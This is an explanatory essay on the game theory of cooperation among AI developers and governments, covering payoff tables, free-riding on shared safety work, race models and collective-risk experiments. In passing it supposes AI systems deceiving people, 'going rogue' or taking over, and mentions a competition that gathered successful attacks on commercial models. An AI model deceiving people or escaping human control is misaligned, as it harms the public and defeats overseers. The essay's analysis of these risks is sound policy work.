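# Why competing AI developers, governments and other parties do or do not cooperate on safety

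## The parties, what they share and where their interests part

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. Much of it depends on the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division are the best-known American ones, and China has several more. These developers compete for customers, chips and researchers, but a bad enough accident would hurt them all, along with their shareholders, their governments and everyone else. A shared safety project is any arrangement in which separate parties jointly produce, pay for or abide by something that makes AI safer.

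These projects vary widely in how much they require of the parties. In September 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs disclosed that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks, which is joint research or at least the start of it (Kitson, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, 2026). Nuclear power offers an older model for information sharing. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry founded and paid for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shares the results among their operators. OpenAI held it up as an example to AI companies in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019).

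In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan for common standards, audits and a limit on pace, which ABC News described in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He proposed that the United States and its adversaries test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, possibly through a global standards body. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said OpenAI would follow. To limit pace, Amodei proposed a "speed limit" on AI models that develop improved versions of themselves. He ranked a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses as the easiest international deal and the speed limit as the hardest, which roughly matches how much each side would have to give up.

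### Who has a stake

Safety work brings developers fewer accidents, fewer lawsuits and more trusting customers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the drawbacks: testing takes money and time, some profitable products never ship, and a careful company may lose its lead. The lead can be worth a lot, because the first company to market can lock in customers and buy up scarce hardware, data and talent. But it can also be worth very little, because latecomers can copy the front-runner's research and wait for the rules to settle, and in some industries they do better. When coming first brings little advantage, the pressure to cut corners mostly goes away, so the paper's analysis depends on coming first being at least moderately valuable.

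Developers also disagree about what safety requires. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in the last week of July 2026, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta presented broad access to powerful AI as the safeguard against a future controlled by a handful of companies and governments.

Investors have a financial stake in the leading AI developers staying ahead. Roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and a third of American wealth depends on those shares, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A slowdown would cost shareholders money soon and visibly, whereas a catastrophe might never happen. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic called for a slower pace while it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.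 Altman, by contrast, said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

Governments fear AI itself, which gives them a reason to slow its development, but they also fear falling behind foreign rivals if they do. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that models "going rogue" would put much of the country's digital infrastructure at risk. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed any further.

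Safety institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, are government bodies that test models. Outside evaluators are independent organisations that do similar work. Shared projects give both access to systems they could not otherwise examine. Both also risk becoming dependent. An evaluator working inside a company learns more than one outside, but has more to lose by publishing something the company dislikes. An institute answers to a government that may want its own country's developers to win.

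The public stands to gain medicines and economic growth from AI, and delay harms people too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But the public also suffers harms that no developer pays for, which economists call externalities. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as the cars' owners. Liability law corrects for this only in part, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns, and the damage from the largest disasters would exceed that. Safety that protects everyone, whoever paid for it, is a public good.

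### One table, several games

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to do their part in a shared project (cooperate) or withhold it (defect). A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one party, including profit, risk and reputation. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
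| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B cooperates, developer A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So A defects either way. B reasons the same way, and they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Mutual defection is its only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either developer could gain 2 by defecting alone.

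Suppose the reward for defecting alone falls from 5 to 2, perhaps because customers shun a company that skips the common tests. A now does better by cooperating if the other side cooperates (3 rather than 2), but still does better by defecting if the other side defects (1 rather than 0). Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Once both sides cooperate, neither has a reason to cheat. The obstacle is each side's doubt that the other will cooperate.

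Suppose A thinks B will cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating then brings A 3*p* on average, and defecting brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is *p* + 1. Cooperating is at least as good when 3*p* ≥ *p* + 1, that is, when *p* is at least one half, so a developer in this game should cooperate if it thinks its rival is at least as likely to cooperate as to defect.

If mutual defection in the first table is a disaster, worth −5 instead of 1, each developer still does better by defecting against a cooperator (5 against 3), but it now does better by cooperating against a defector (0 against −5). This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other. Leaving aside randomised choices, it has two stable outcomes, and in each of them one developer defects and the other cooperates. The more confident A is that its rival will cooperate, the more reason A has to defect. By the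 same arithmetic as before, A should cooperate only while *p* is below 5/7. Making the shared disaster worse makes each side readier to yield, but it also rewards whichever side can look reckless.

### Five ways to change the numbers

Askell and colleagues use letters for the payoffs in the table: *a* when both cooperate, *b* for cooperating alone, *c* for defecting alone and *d* when both defect. A developer cooperates when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*, where *p* is the probability it assigns to the other developer cooperating. From this they draw five factors that favour cooperation, one for each variable. In OpenAI's examples, which start from the stag hunt above, a modest change in any single payoff lowers the *p* a developer needs from one half to a third.

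| Factor | What changes | Trust then needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* itself rises | 1/2, as before | Companies disclose what they spend on safety |
| Shared upside | Both cooperate: 3 to 4 | 1/3 | Fraud and risk staff from different firms meet to swap methods |
| Low exposure | Cooperate alone: 0 to 0.5 | 1/3 | EU rules required lead-free solder, so a firm that kept using lead was no threat to those that switched |
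| Low advantage | Defect alone: 2 to 1 | 1/3 | A USB plug that departs from the standard fits almost nothing |
| Shared downside | Both defect: 1 to 0.5 | 1/3 | Three Mile Island damaged the whole nuclear industry, which then set up INPO |

The factors are much weaker in the prisoner's dilemma. There, cooperating leaves a developer 1 worse off if the other defects and 2 worse off if the other cooperates, so greater trust makes defection more tempting. Raising the lone cooperator's payoff above 1 only turns the dilemma into chicken. For cooperation to be the best response to cooperation, the 5 in the left-hand column has to fall below the 3, or the 3 has to rise above the 5. Askell and colleagues warn that trust can backfire in chicken and similar games, but the same warning applies to the one-off prisoner's dilemma. They would answer that real developers meet repeatedly, which makes trust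 worth having. They also concede that the table is crude, because cooperation comes in degrees and a company can defect unintentionally by failing to foresee what investing too little in safety will lead to.

### Which game is AI development?

Public discussion mostly assumes that AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Axios called their position a classic case. The 1,171 employees of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition for tools to slow automated AI research, described every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. That pressure is real, but it doesn't show that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, because nobody wants to slow down alone in a stag hunt either. The two games differ in what a developer would do if it knew that the others were holding back.

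Those who think a party would race regardless expect the winner to take everything. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes two of them before arguing against them. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a lag of months could become permanent, so any treaty would tempt its members to break out of it. Hunter Ash argued that a country can build nuclear weapons and keep them in reserve, but that building a dominant AI is the same act as using it. The side that kept the agreement would then have no way to retaliate.

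The essay's reply is a calculation in which neither side building is worth 0, winning the race is worth *W*, and losing control of the winning AI is worth −*D*. If the chance of losing control is *q*, then building while the other side abstains is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. That falls below 0 when *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), and above that threshold the game is a stag hunt. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. One reader objected that a leader who expects victory to bring a vastly longer life might value winning far more highly, which would raise the threshold. A bigger difficulty is that the essay compares building with not building at all, while developers in 2026 are choosing between building fast and building more slowly. For that choice, *q* should be only the risk that speed adds, which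 may well be below 10%.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), avoids the problem by including a loss from acceleration itself. In its model, two countries race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The first to arrive gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one country accelerates, the careful one has a chance *x*, below one half, of arriving first. If either accelerates, both lose *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and otherwise a stag hunt, a type of coordination game. If *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.25, the threshold for *c* is 20. When *c* is 10, a country's expected payoff is 70 if it accelerates alone and 60 if both are careful, so both accelerate. When *c* is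 30, the payoff from accelerating alone falls to 50, and both stay careful if each expects the other to.

Chicken cannot arise in this model, because the model assumes that the second country to accelerate adds no further danger. Abraham and colleagues list that assumption among the model's limits. If the cost stays at 10 but the second racer adds a further 25, mutual acceleration has a payoff of 25, less than the 30 for staying careful alone, and the game becomes chicken. That version is worth taking seriously if two reckless projects are much more dangerous than one.

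*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes the payoffs in the case for racing. In its reconstruction of that case, a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both refrain, 2 if both race and 0 for refraining alone. The paper lowers the 2 to 1 because racing raises several separate risks, including AI takeover and preventive war. It lowers the 4 to 3 because a lead may not bring domination, since a rival only slightly behind can still defend itself, steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. Racing alone then scores the same as mutual restraint, which puts the game on the border of a stag hunt, but racing is still never the worse choice. The rest of the paper's case is that racing provokes the other side to race. It also claimed, in mid-2025, that no true race to AGI was yet under way, and that claim has held up poorly.

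Developers may also prefer racing together to holding back together. Game theorists call this a deadlock. The developers then have nothing to gain from jointly holding back, though the public may still lose. Each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has this structure, since two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each. But risk accumulates over the whole race. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Once the chance of disaster passes about 13%, mutual safety is worth more and the players face a dilemma. *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of the race, likewise found that private and common interests conflict only under specific conditions.

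*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their development speed at every moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. The further the leading model gets ahead of safety, the more likely a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The firms can race or pace, which means holding development to a speed that safety can match. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. When it is moderate, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and when it is high, only pacing is an equilibrium of the two. The model also shows when joint pacing is worth more to the firms than joint racing. For example, if racing together would raise profits by 10% a year and safety advances at half the top speed, pacing gives up five percentage points of growth, so it is worth more once racing carries a disaster risk above roughly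 5% a year. The firms in this model count only their own lost profits, and any concern for the rest of the world would lead them to favour pacing at a lower level of risk.

So the parties disagree mainly about how much danger speed adds and how much a lead is worth, and nobody has measured either well. Most of the models also assume that both sides assign the same payoffs. Suppose developer A puts the reward for defecting alone at 2 and developer B puts it at 5. B will defect whatever A does. A would cooperate if B did, but it expects B to defect, so it defects too. One party that doubts the danger is therefore enough to bring back the worse outcome for both.

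Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX and the chair of Google DeepMind all endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace. Berkowitz saw no sign of a similar change of mind in China. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. The endorsements fit a stag hunt, where each party needs to hear that the others are willing. They also fit a prisoner's dilemma, where a developer that planned to keep racing would have had good reason to post the same thing.

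## Free-riding on shared safety work

Developers can endorse a slower pace in public at almost no expense, but safety work takes money, staff and computing time, and much of the benefit goes to companies that did none of it. Free-riding means benefiting from a public good while leaving others to provide it. The American economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued, against the assumption of many political scientists, that people with a common interest usually won't act on it unless the group is small, someone compels them, or those who contribute get something that the others don't. He called such a reward a selective incentive. An example is the cheap insurance that a trade association gives its members.

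### A common fund

Suppose four developers hold 100 each and can put any part of it into a fund for safety work. Every unit in the fund returns 0.4 to each of the four, whoever gave it. If all give everything, the fund holds 400 and each developer ends with 160. If three give everything and one gives nothing, the fund holds 300, so the three contributors end with 120 each, while the free-rider gets the same 120 plus the 100 it kept and ends with 220. If none gives, each keeps 100.

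A player who contributes one unit to the fund gets back 0.4 units and so loses 0.6, whatever the others do, but the four players together get back 1.6 units. This is a four-player prisoner's dilemma, and its only Nash equilibrium is for nobody to contribute.

Safety work usually has diminishing returns, because the first tests of a model find the worst faults and later ones find less. Suppose each unit of work costs 1 and, once the developers have paid for *G* units in total, the next is worth 20/*G* to each of them. A developer on its own would pay for 20 units. Four developers acting together would pay for 80, since the next unit is then worth 0.25 to each and 1 to the group. If the four decide separately, they still stop at a total of 20, a quarter of what they should fund, because no developer gains by paying for another unit.

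If one developer has twice as much at stake, the next unit is worth 40/*G* to it, and it pays for 40 units alone. The other three then value the next unit at 0.5 and give nothing. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small. A large developer that pays for most of its industry's safety research may therefore be acting from self-interest. The total in this example is still well short of the 100 units that would be best for the four developers together.

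Public funding may not increase the total amount of shared safety work, because developers can respond by spending less. If a government pays for 10 units of the same work, the large developer cuts its own spending from 40 to 30 and the total stays the same. A grant adds nothing until it exceeds the 40 units that the developer would have bought anyway. Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian analysed this kind of offset in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986). Grants do more good when they go to work that no company would have funded.

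### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Each unit given to the fund counts the same, whoever gives it. Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) that many public goods don't work like that. If each landowner on a low-lying island builds a stretch of sea wall, whether everyone floods depends on the lowest stretch. When several missile-defense batteries fire at one incoming missile, only the best shot matters.

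The table shows all three versions with the four developers. A unit of safety returns 0.4 to each developer when contributions add up, and 1.6 when only the smallest or the largest contribution counts. These returns are set so that each developer ends up with 160 in every version if all four contribute fully.

| | Sum | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the level of safety | The total | The smallest contribution | The largest contribution |
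| All give 100 | 160 each | 160 each | 160 each |
| Three give 100, one gives nothing | Free-rider 220, others 120 | Free-rider 100, others 0 | Free-rider 260, others 160 |
| Only one gives 100 | Giver 40, others 140 | Giver 0, others 100 | Giver 160, others 260 |
| Equilibria | Nobody gives | All give the same amount, whatever it is | One gives everything, the rest nothing |

Each incident report adds to what is known about how AI systems fail, and so does each hour of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A public competition that Zou and colleagues described in 2025 collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 commercial AI systems. Each newly recorded attack helps every company that can read it somewhat, but each company would rather someone else did the work of finding it.

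Safeguards against misuse are closer to a sea wall, which protects only as well as its lowest section. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon, and whom three models refuse, will try a fourth. That may well be an open-weight model, which anybody can download and strip of its safeguards. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three to twelve months on common benchmarks, so even excellent safeguards on a closed model may hold back a given capability for only that long.

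The weakest-link game is a stag hunt with many possible levels of effort. Nobody gains by free-riding, but a developer wastes its effort if it is the only careful one. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil (1990) had groups of 14 to 16 students play such a game, and within ten rounds the groups had fallen to the lowest level of effort. Pairs who kept the same partner mostly reached the highest. This is mildly encouraging for an industry with few leading companies, though a single company that sees the payoffs differently is enough to lower safety for all of them.

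In this weakest-link game, developers can also benefit themselves by giving a safeguard to a competitor that can't afford to build one. If one of the four developers has no money, the other three gain nothing by contributing, so each keeps its 100. If each instead gives the fourth 25, all four can contribute 75, and each ends with 120.

Research is often a best-shot good. Once someone finds and publishes a way to detect deception in a model, nobody else has to find it. When the finding is worth its cost to a single developer, the game is chicken, and each developer would prefer that another do the research. When it isn't, nobody does the research. If each developer's return is 0.4 instead of 1.6, a lone researcher spends 100 to get back 40, although the four together would get 160. Joint funding solves that problem and avoids paying for the same discovery four times.

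A safety project can change from one type of public good to another. An effective test for dangerous capabilities is a best-shot good while someone is inventing it. Once it exists, it protects people only as well as the least careful developer applies it.

### Safer products and private returns

The obvious selective incentive in AI is that a safer product may sell better. In the common fund, a developer would contribute unprompted if each unit it contributed also brought it a private return of 0.6. Tsoy (2026) modelled the strength of this incentive in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, for example travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. When the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency faces penalties or loses reputation. The provider first decides how much safety training to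 do. It then bargains with each agency over the fee, each agency adds its own safety training, and finally the agencies compete for customers.

An agency's cost per sale is *a* + *b*/*N*^*β*, where *N* is the effective amount of safety data behind its chatbot, *a* is the cost with perfect training, *b* is the penalty for imperfect training, and *β* measures how quickly more data helps. *N* equals *k* + *n*^*ρ*, where *k* is the agency's own data and *n* is the provider's. The exponent *ρ* is between 0 and 1 because the provider's data fits the agency's business less well. Each agency has a target for *N* and adds enough of its own data to reach it. If the provider supplies more data, the agencies add correspondingly less, and *N* rises only once they add none. Government grants are offset in the same way, as described above.

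Competition raises what the agencies spend on safety, relative to what would be most profitable for the industry. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes some of its extra business from the others, which is a gain for the agency but not for the industry. By Tsoy's formulas, if four agencies offer services that are halfway to being interchangeable, a cut in costs is worth twice as much to the agency that makes it as to the industry, and with *β* = 1 the agency's target for *N* is about 41% higher than the level that would be most profitable for the industry. That target is still too low if customers' gains also count, and with four agencies it becomes too high only when their services are more than two-thirds interchangeable. Adding competitors also has a drawback for safety, because each agency then sells less and has less to gain from training.

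The provider is in a worse position because its training helps every agency at once, but it bargains with each one separately and captures only part of the gain. The agencies would together be willing to pay for more training than it provides. If the provider charges a subscription, has half the bargaining power, and *ρ* is one half, it invests about a quarter of what would maximise the industry's profit, as long as the agencies still do some training of their own. Frontier developers are the providers in this model, so the encouraging result about competition applies mostly to their customers.

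Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents. Moving part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider passes the cost on. New liability raises investment if training can prevent most of the accidents, but may lower it if training can't, because the liability then mainly makes the business less profitable.

The model leaves out catastrophic risks, and everyone in it is motivated to improve safety by accidents that cost some firm money. Many harms are externalities that never cost these firms anything, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Private returns should therefore do most to reduce frequent, embarrassing failures that customers notice, and least to reduce rare disasters or harm to outsiders.

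### Findings that leak anyway

A company also gains less from safety research if its rivals can copy the results. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that they usually can, because the research produces ideas and algorithms, which spread more easily than machines do. Most of the cost of the research comes up front, and this, together with the ease of copying, leads companies to spend too little on exploratory work.

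Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin's *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988) shows when joint research helps. In their model, two firms do research that lowers production costs, and a share *s* of each firm's findings leaks to the other. One unit of research by firm A lowers A's cost per item by 1 and B's by *s*. Because demand in the model is linear, A's sales rise in proportion to 2 − *s*, and B's change in proportion to 2*s* − 1. A's research therefore reduces B's sales if *s* is below ½ and increases them if *s* is above ½.

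A firm that sets its research budget alone counts only the effect on itself, 2 − *s*, so leaks discourage research. Two firms that set their budgets together, while still competing for customers, count the effects on both, which add up to 1 + *s*. They do more research than separate firms when 1 + *s* is greater than 2 − *s*, which happens when more than half of each finding leaks. If demand has a slope of 1 and *x* units of research cost 2*x*², for example, joint budgeting raises research by 61% when 80% leaks and lowers it by 36% when 20% leaks. Research falls in the second case because each firm had been doing it partly to beat the other, and the agreement removes that incentive.

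AI safety findings spread through published papers and through researchers who change employers, which favours joint funding. The half-way mark is probably too strict for safety because the model counts only lower costs, while a developer also gains when a rival avoids an accident that would have damaged the whole industry. For research that a company can keep to itself, however, a joint budget could become an agreement to do less of it.

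Mandatory insurance could make every developer pay for shared safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers requiring developers to buy cover from a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Since the mutual would pay for its members' accidents, it would have reason to fund research that prevents them, and no developer could benefit from that research without paying premiums. In effect, the law would force rivals into a joint venture on safety research. The proposal still leaves a role for public grants.

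### What rivals have reason to share

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of a meeting in Singapore that May. Its more than 100 contributors, from 13 countries, included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The document identifies "areas of mutual interest", where a developer gives up little competitive advantage by sharing and an accident anywhere would hurt all developers. It compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but share safety information.

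Filters that remove harmful material from training data are the clearest case of safety work that developers can share. They are easy to pass on, and no developer benefits from having child abuse images or bioweapon protocols in its data. The document also lists tests for dangerous capabilities, thresholds for how much risk is too much, and shared reporting of incidents, similar to the way aircraft makers pool accident data.

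Three further areas of safety work have little value unless more than one developer takes part. Open-weight models spread across borders and no single company can recall them, so managing their risks is a shared problem. Standards for identifying AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) work only if most of the industry adopts them. Mechanisms built into chips could let a company or country prove, without revealing its trade secrets, that it is keeping an agreement.

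These are cases where developers lose little by sharing, as the document implies by excluding sensitive intellectual property. Other safety research is harder to give away because it has commercial uses. The Consensus warns, for instance, that techniques for overseeing systems more capable than their overseers could also help developers build systems that people can't reliably monitor. Such a technique may be very profitable for its owner, which helps get it funded but also gives the owner a reason to keep it secret.

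Sharing safety knowledge also does not ensure that companies apply it. According to the Consensus, researchers had predicted some prominent incidents of the previous year and had known for years how to prevent them, but market incentives were not enough to get the fixes adopted. The knowledge was already a public good in those cases, but each company has to pay for the work of applying it.

### Experiments on avoiding a shared loss

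Much of the case for shared safety work is that it could help avoid a disaster, and researchers have tested how groups behave when they face one. In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave students €40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it didn't, everyone lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the experiment.

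A student who paid a fair share of €2 a round would keep €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody in the group paid, each student could expect to keep an average of €4 when the risk was 90%, €20 when it was 50% and €36 when it was 10%. Five of ten groups reached the target at 90% risk, one of ten at 50%, and none at 10%. A high risk therefore helped a great deal, but half the groups facing it still failed, even though success would have left every member far better off than if nobody had paid.

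Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how people cooperate to avoid a loss when nobody knows the threshold that triggers it. They put 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip purchased paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In the basic version, every member lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

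With the threshold fixed at 150, a student whose nine partners buy 15 chips each does best to buy 15 too, because that costs €6 and buying nothing would bring on the €15 loss. In another version, a spinning wheel set the threshold anywhere from 100 to 200 after the students had bought their chips. Within that range, an extra chip cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each student. Including the €0.05 payment, the chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group, but it costs €1. Each student therefore does better not to buy it, even though the group would gain, so the uncertain threshold makes the game work like the common fund again instead of a stag hunt.

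| What the students did not know | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips per group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Threshold (100 to 200) | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the threshold ruined cooperation, while uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. With a known threshold, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and the two failures each came from a single student who fell far short of a pledge. When only the threshold was uncertain, groups proposed higher targets, about 166 chips on average, but 82% of students bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

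Narrowing the uncertainty about a threshold may not help until the uncertainty is small enough. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) predicts that cooperation will succeed if the uncertainty is below a certain level and fail if it is above it. With the payoffs of the 2012 experiment, the possible thresholds can span at most about 16 chips, because only then is the last chip worth the €1 a student pays for it. Halving the range from 100 chips to 50 would leave the students' incentives almost as bad as before. Even so, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate more when they know that a threshold exists somewhere than when there isn't one.

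Milinski and Stefania Innocenti tested whether small disasters make people cooperate, using groups of six, some of which suffered losses along the way if they had paid in too little. The Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026) reports that contributions rose just before each possible loss and soon fell back. About 40% of players consistently held back and let the others fill the gap, which the others often did because they would otherwise have lost everything themselves. The Max Planck Society concludes that such players can't be disciplined. That conclusion is too strong if the shared loss was the only pressure on them, since fines or expulsion might have worked.

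### From students to companies

In most of these games, group members don't compete with one another. Mokos, Vásárhelyi and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Competition, Earned Money and Personal Characteristics in Climate Games*, added competition to an experiment with 288 people in groups of six. Without competition, everyone in a group that missed its target kept half of their remaining money. With it, the two richest members kept 90%, the middle two 50% and the poorest two 10%, so people who had paid in generously had less money left and also tended to keep a smaller share of it. Paying nothing was then the best choice whatever the others did. Yet only 6 of the 144 people in the competitive version paid nothing throughout, the same number as in the other version. Competitive groups reached the target less often, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 24 groups in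 each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The share of free-riders in a laboratory, whether 40% or another figure, is weak evidence of how companies such as OpenAI or Alibaba will behave, and it would be unwise to expect the same restraint from them. The participants were playing for about €8 in food vouchers, and many people will give up that much to be decent. A company's managers answer to shareholders and work out what they would lose by holding back, including the gain from speed.

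The players in these games are also equal and bear the whole loss themselves. Real developers differ in size, so one or two of them may find it worth paying for a good deal of safety work alone, as Olson's argument predicts. But most of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people outside the industry. A risk that looks to the public like losing 90% of everything may look much smaller to a company, which can lose only what it owns, and Milinski's groups did badly when the stakes were lower. The number of parties also matters, since two companies can reach agreements that ten can't.

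The arithmetic of the uncertain threshold should carry over to AI developers, because it doesn't depend on who is playing. Developers don't know how much safety work is enough to prevent a catastrophe, and they don't even have a known range like the 100 to 200 marked on the wheel. Another round of tests lowers the risk for everyone by a small amount that nobody can state, while one company pays for it. Better measurement of AI risks would help, but the dividing line suggests that it may have to become very good before it changes what companies do.

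For climate policy, Barrett and Dannenberg advised changing the payoffs instead of relying on fear of the threshold. They suggested, among other things, technical standards that become more valuable as more parties adopt them, and the standards for AI agents in the Singapore Consensus might work that way. The Consensus also recommends agreed risk thresholds, which would give developers a common number to aim at. But a developer that exceeds a threshold loses nothing unless the others have arranged a penalty.

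## Why each developer goes faster than all would choose

Free-riding explains why developers spend too little on shared safety work, but not why they build so fast. Going faster gives a developer a better chance of beating its rivals, while much of the added danger falls on those rivals and everyone else. Race models estimate how much this speeds developers up, compared with the pace they would choose together.

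### What rivals know about each other

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster and everyone gets 0. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each of the others gets 1 − *e*, where *e* (for enmity) measures how much a team minds losing.

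Disaster becomes more likely as teams become more hostile to each other and, in most cases, as more teams join the race. Wide gaps in capability between teams make it less likely, because cutting back on safety then rarely changes who wins.

Surprisingly, more information can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose full safety and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own, the risk is 33%, and if each knows both, it is 42%. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. But public capabilities can be safer than private ones when teams mind losing less and capability matters less. With *e* = 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 0.5, the risk is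 78% if capabilities are private and 67% if they are public.

In this model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, so a lead only makes winning more likely. They call the strength of this effect decisiveness. In their main example, public information about capabilities is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above 6. At that level, a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 about 95%, on a scale where capabilities run from 0 to 1.44. In less decisive races, openness is safer on balance, because a state that sees it is far behind stops cutting corners to catch up.

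Mistaken beliefs can also speed up a race. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that when the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They also found that a race is more dangerous when the loser's work can also cause a disaster, because the winner's care then protects against only part of the risk.

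For AI developers, disclosing capabilities can therefore have quite different effects from disclosing safety work. A leader that learns a rival is a month behind may become less careful. Learning that the rival has doubled its safety testing doesn't have this effect, unless it also reveals how close the rival is.

### What a month of delay must be worth

The early models show the direction of each pressure. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the pressures separately. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. It has three identical developers, each with its own compute (chips, data centres and electricity). A developer racing at full speed puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research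 and the rest into serving customers. Each developer chooses its capability share once, while its safety share stays at 5%.

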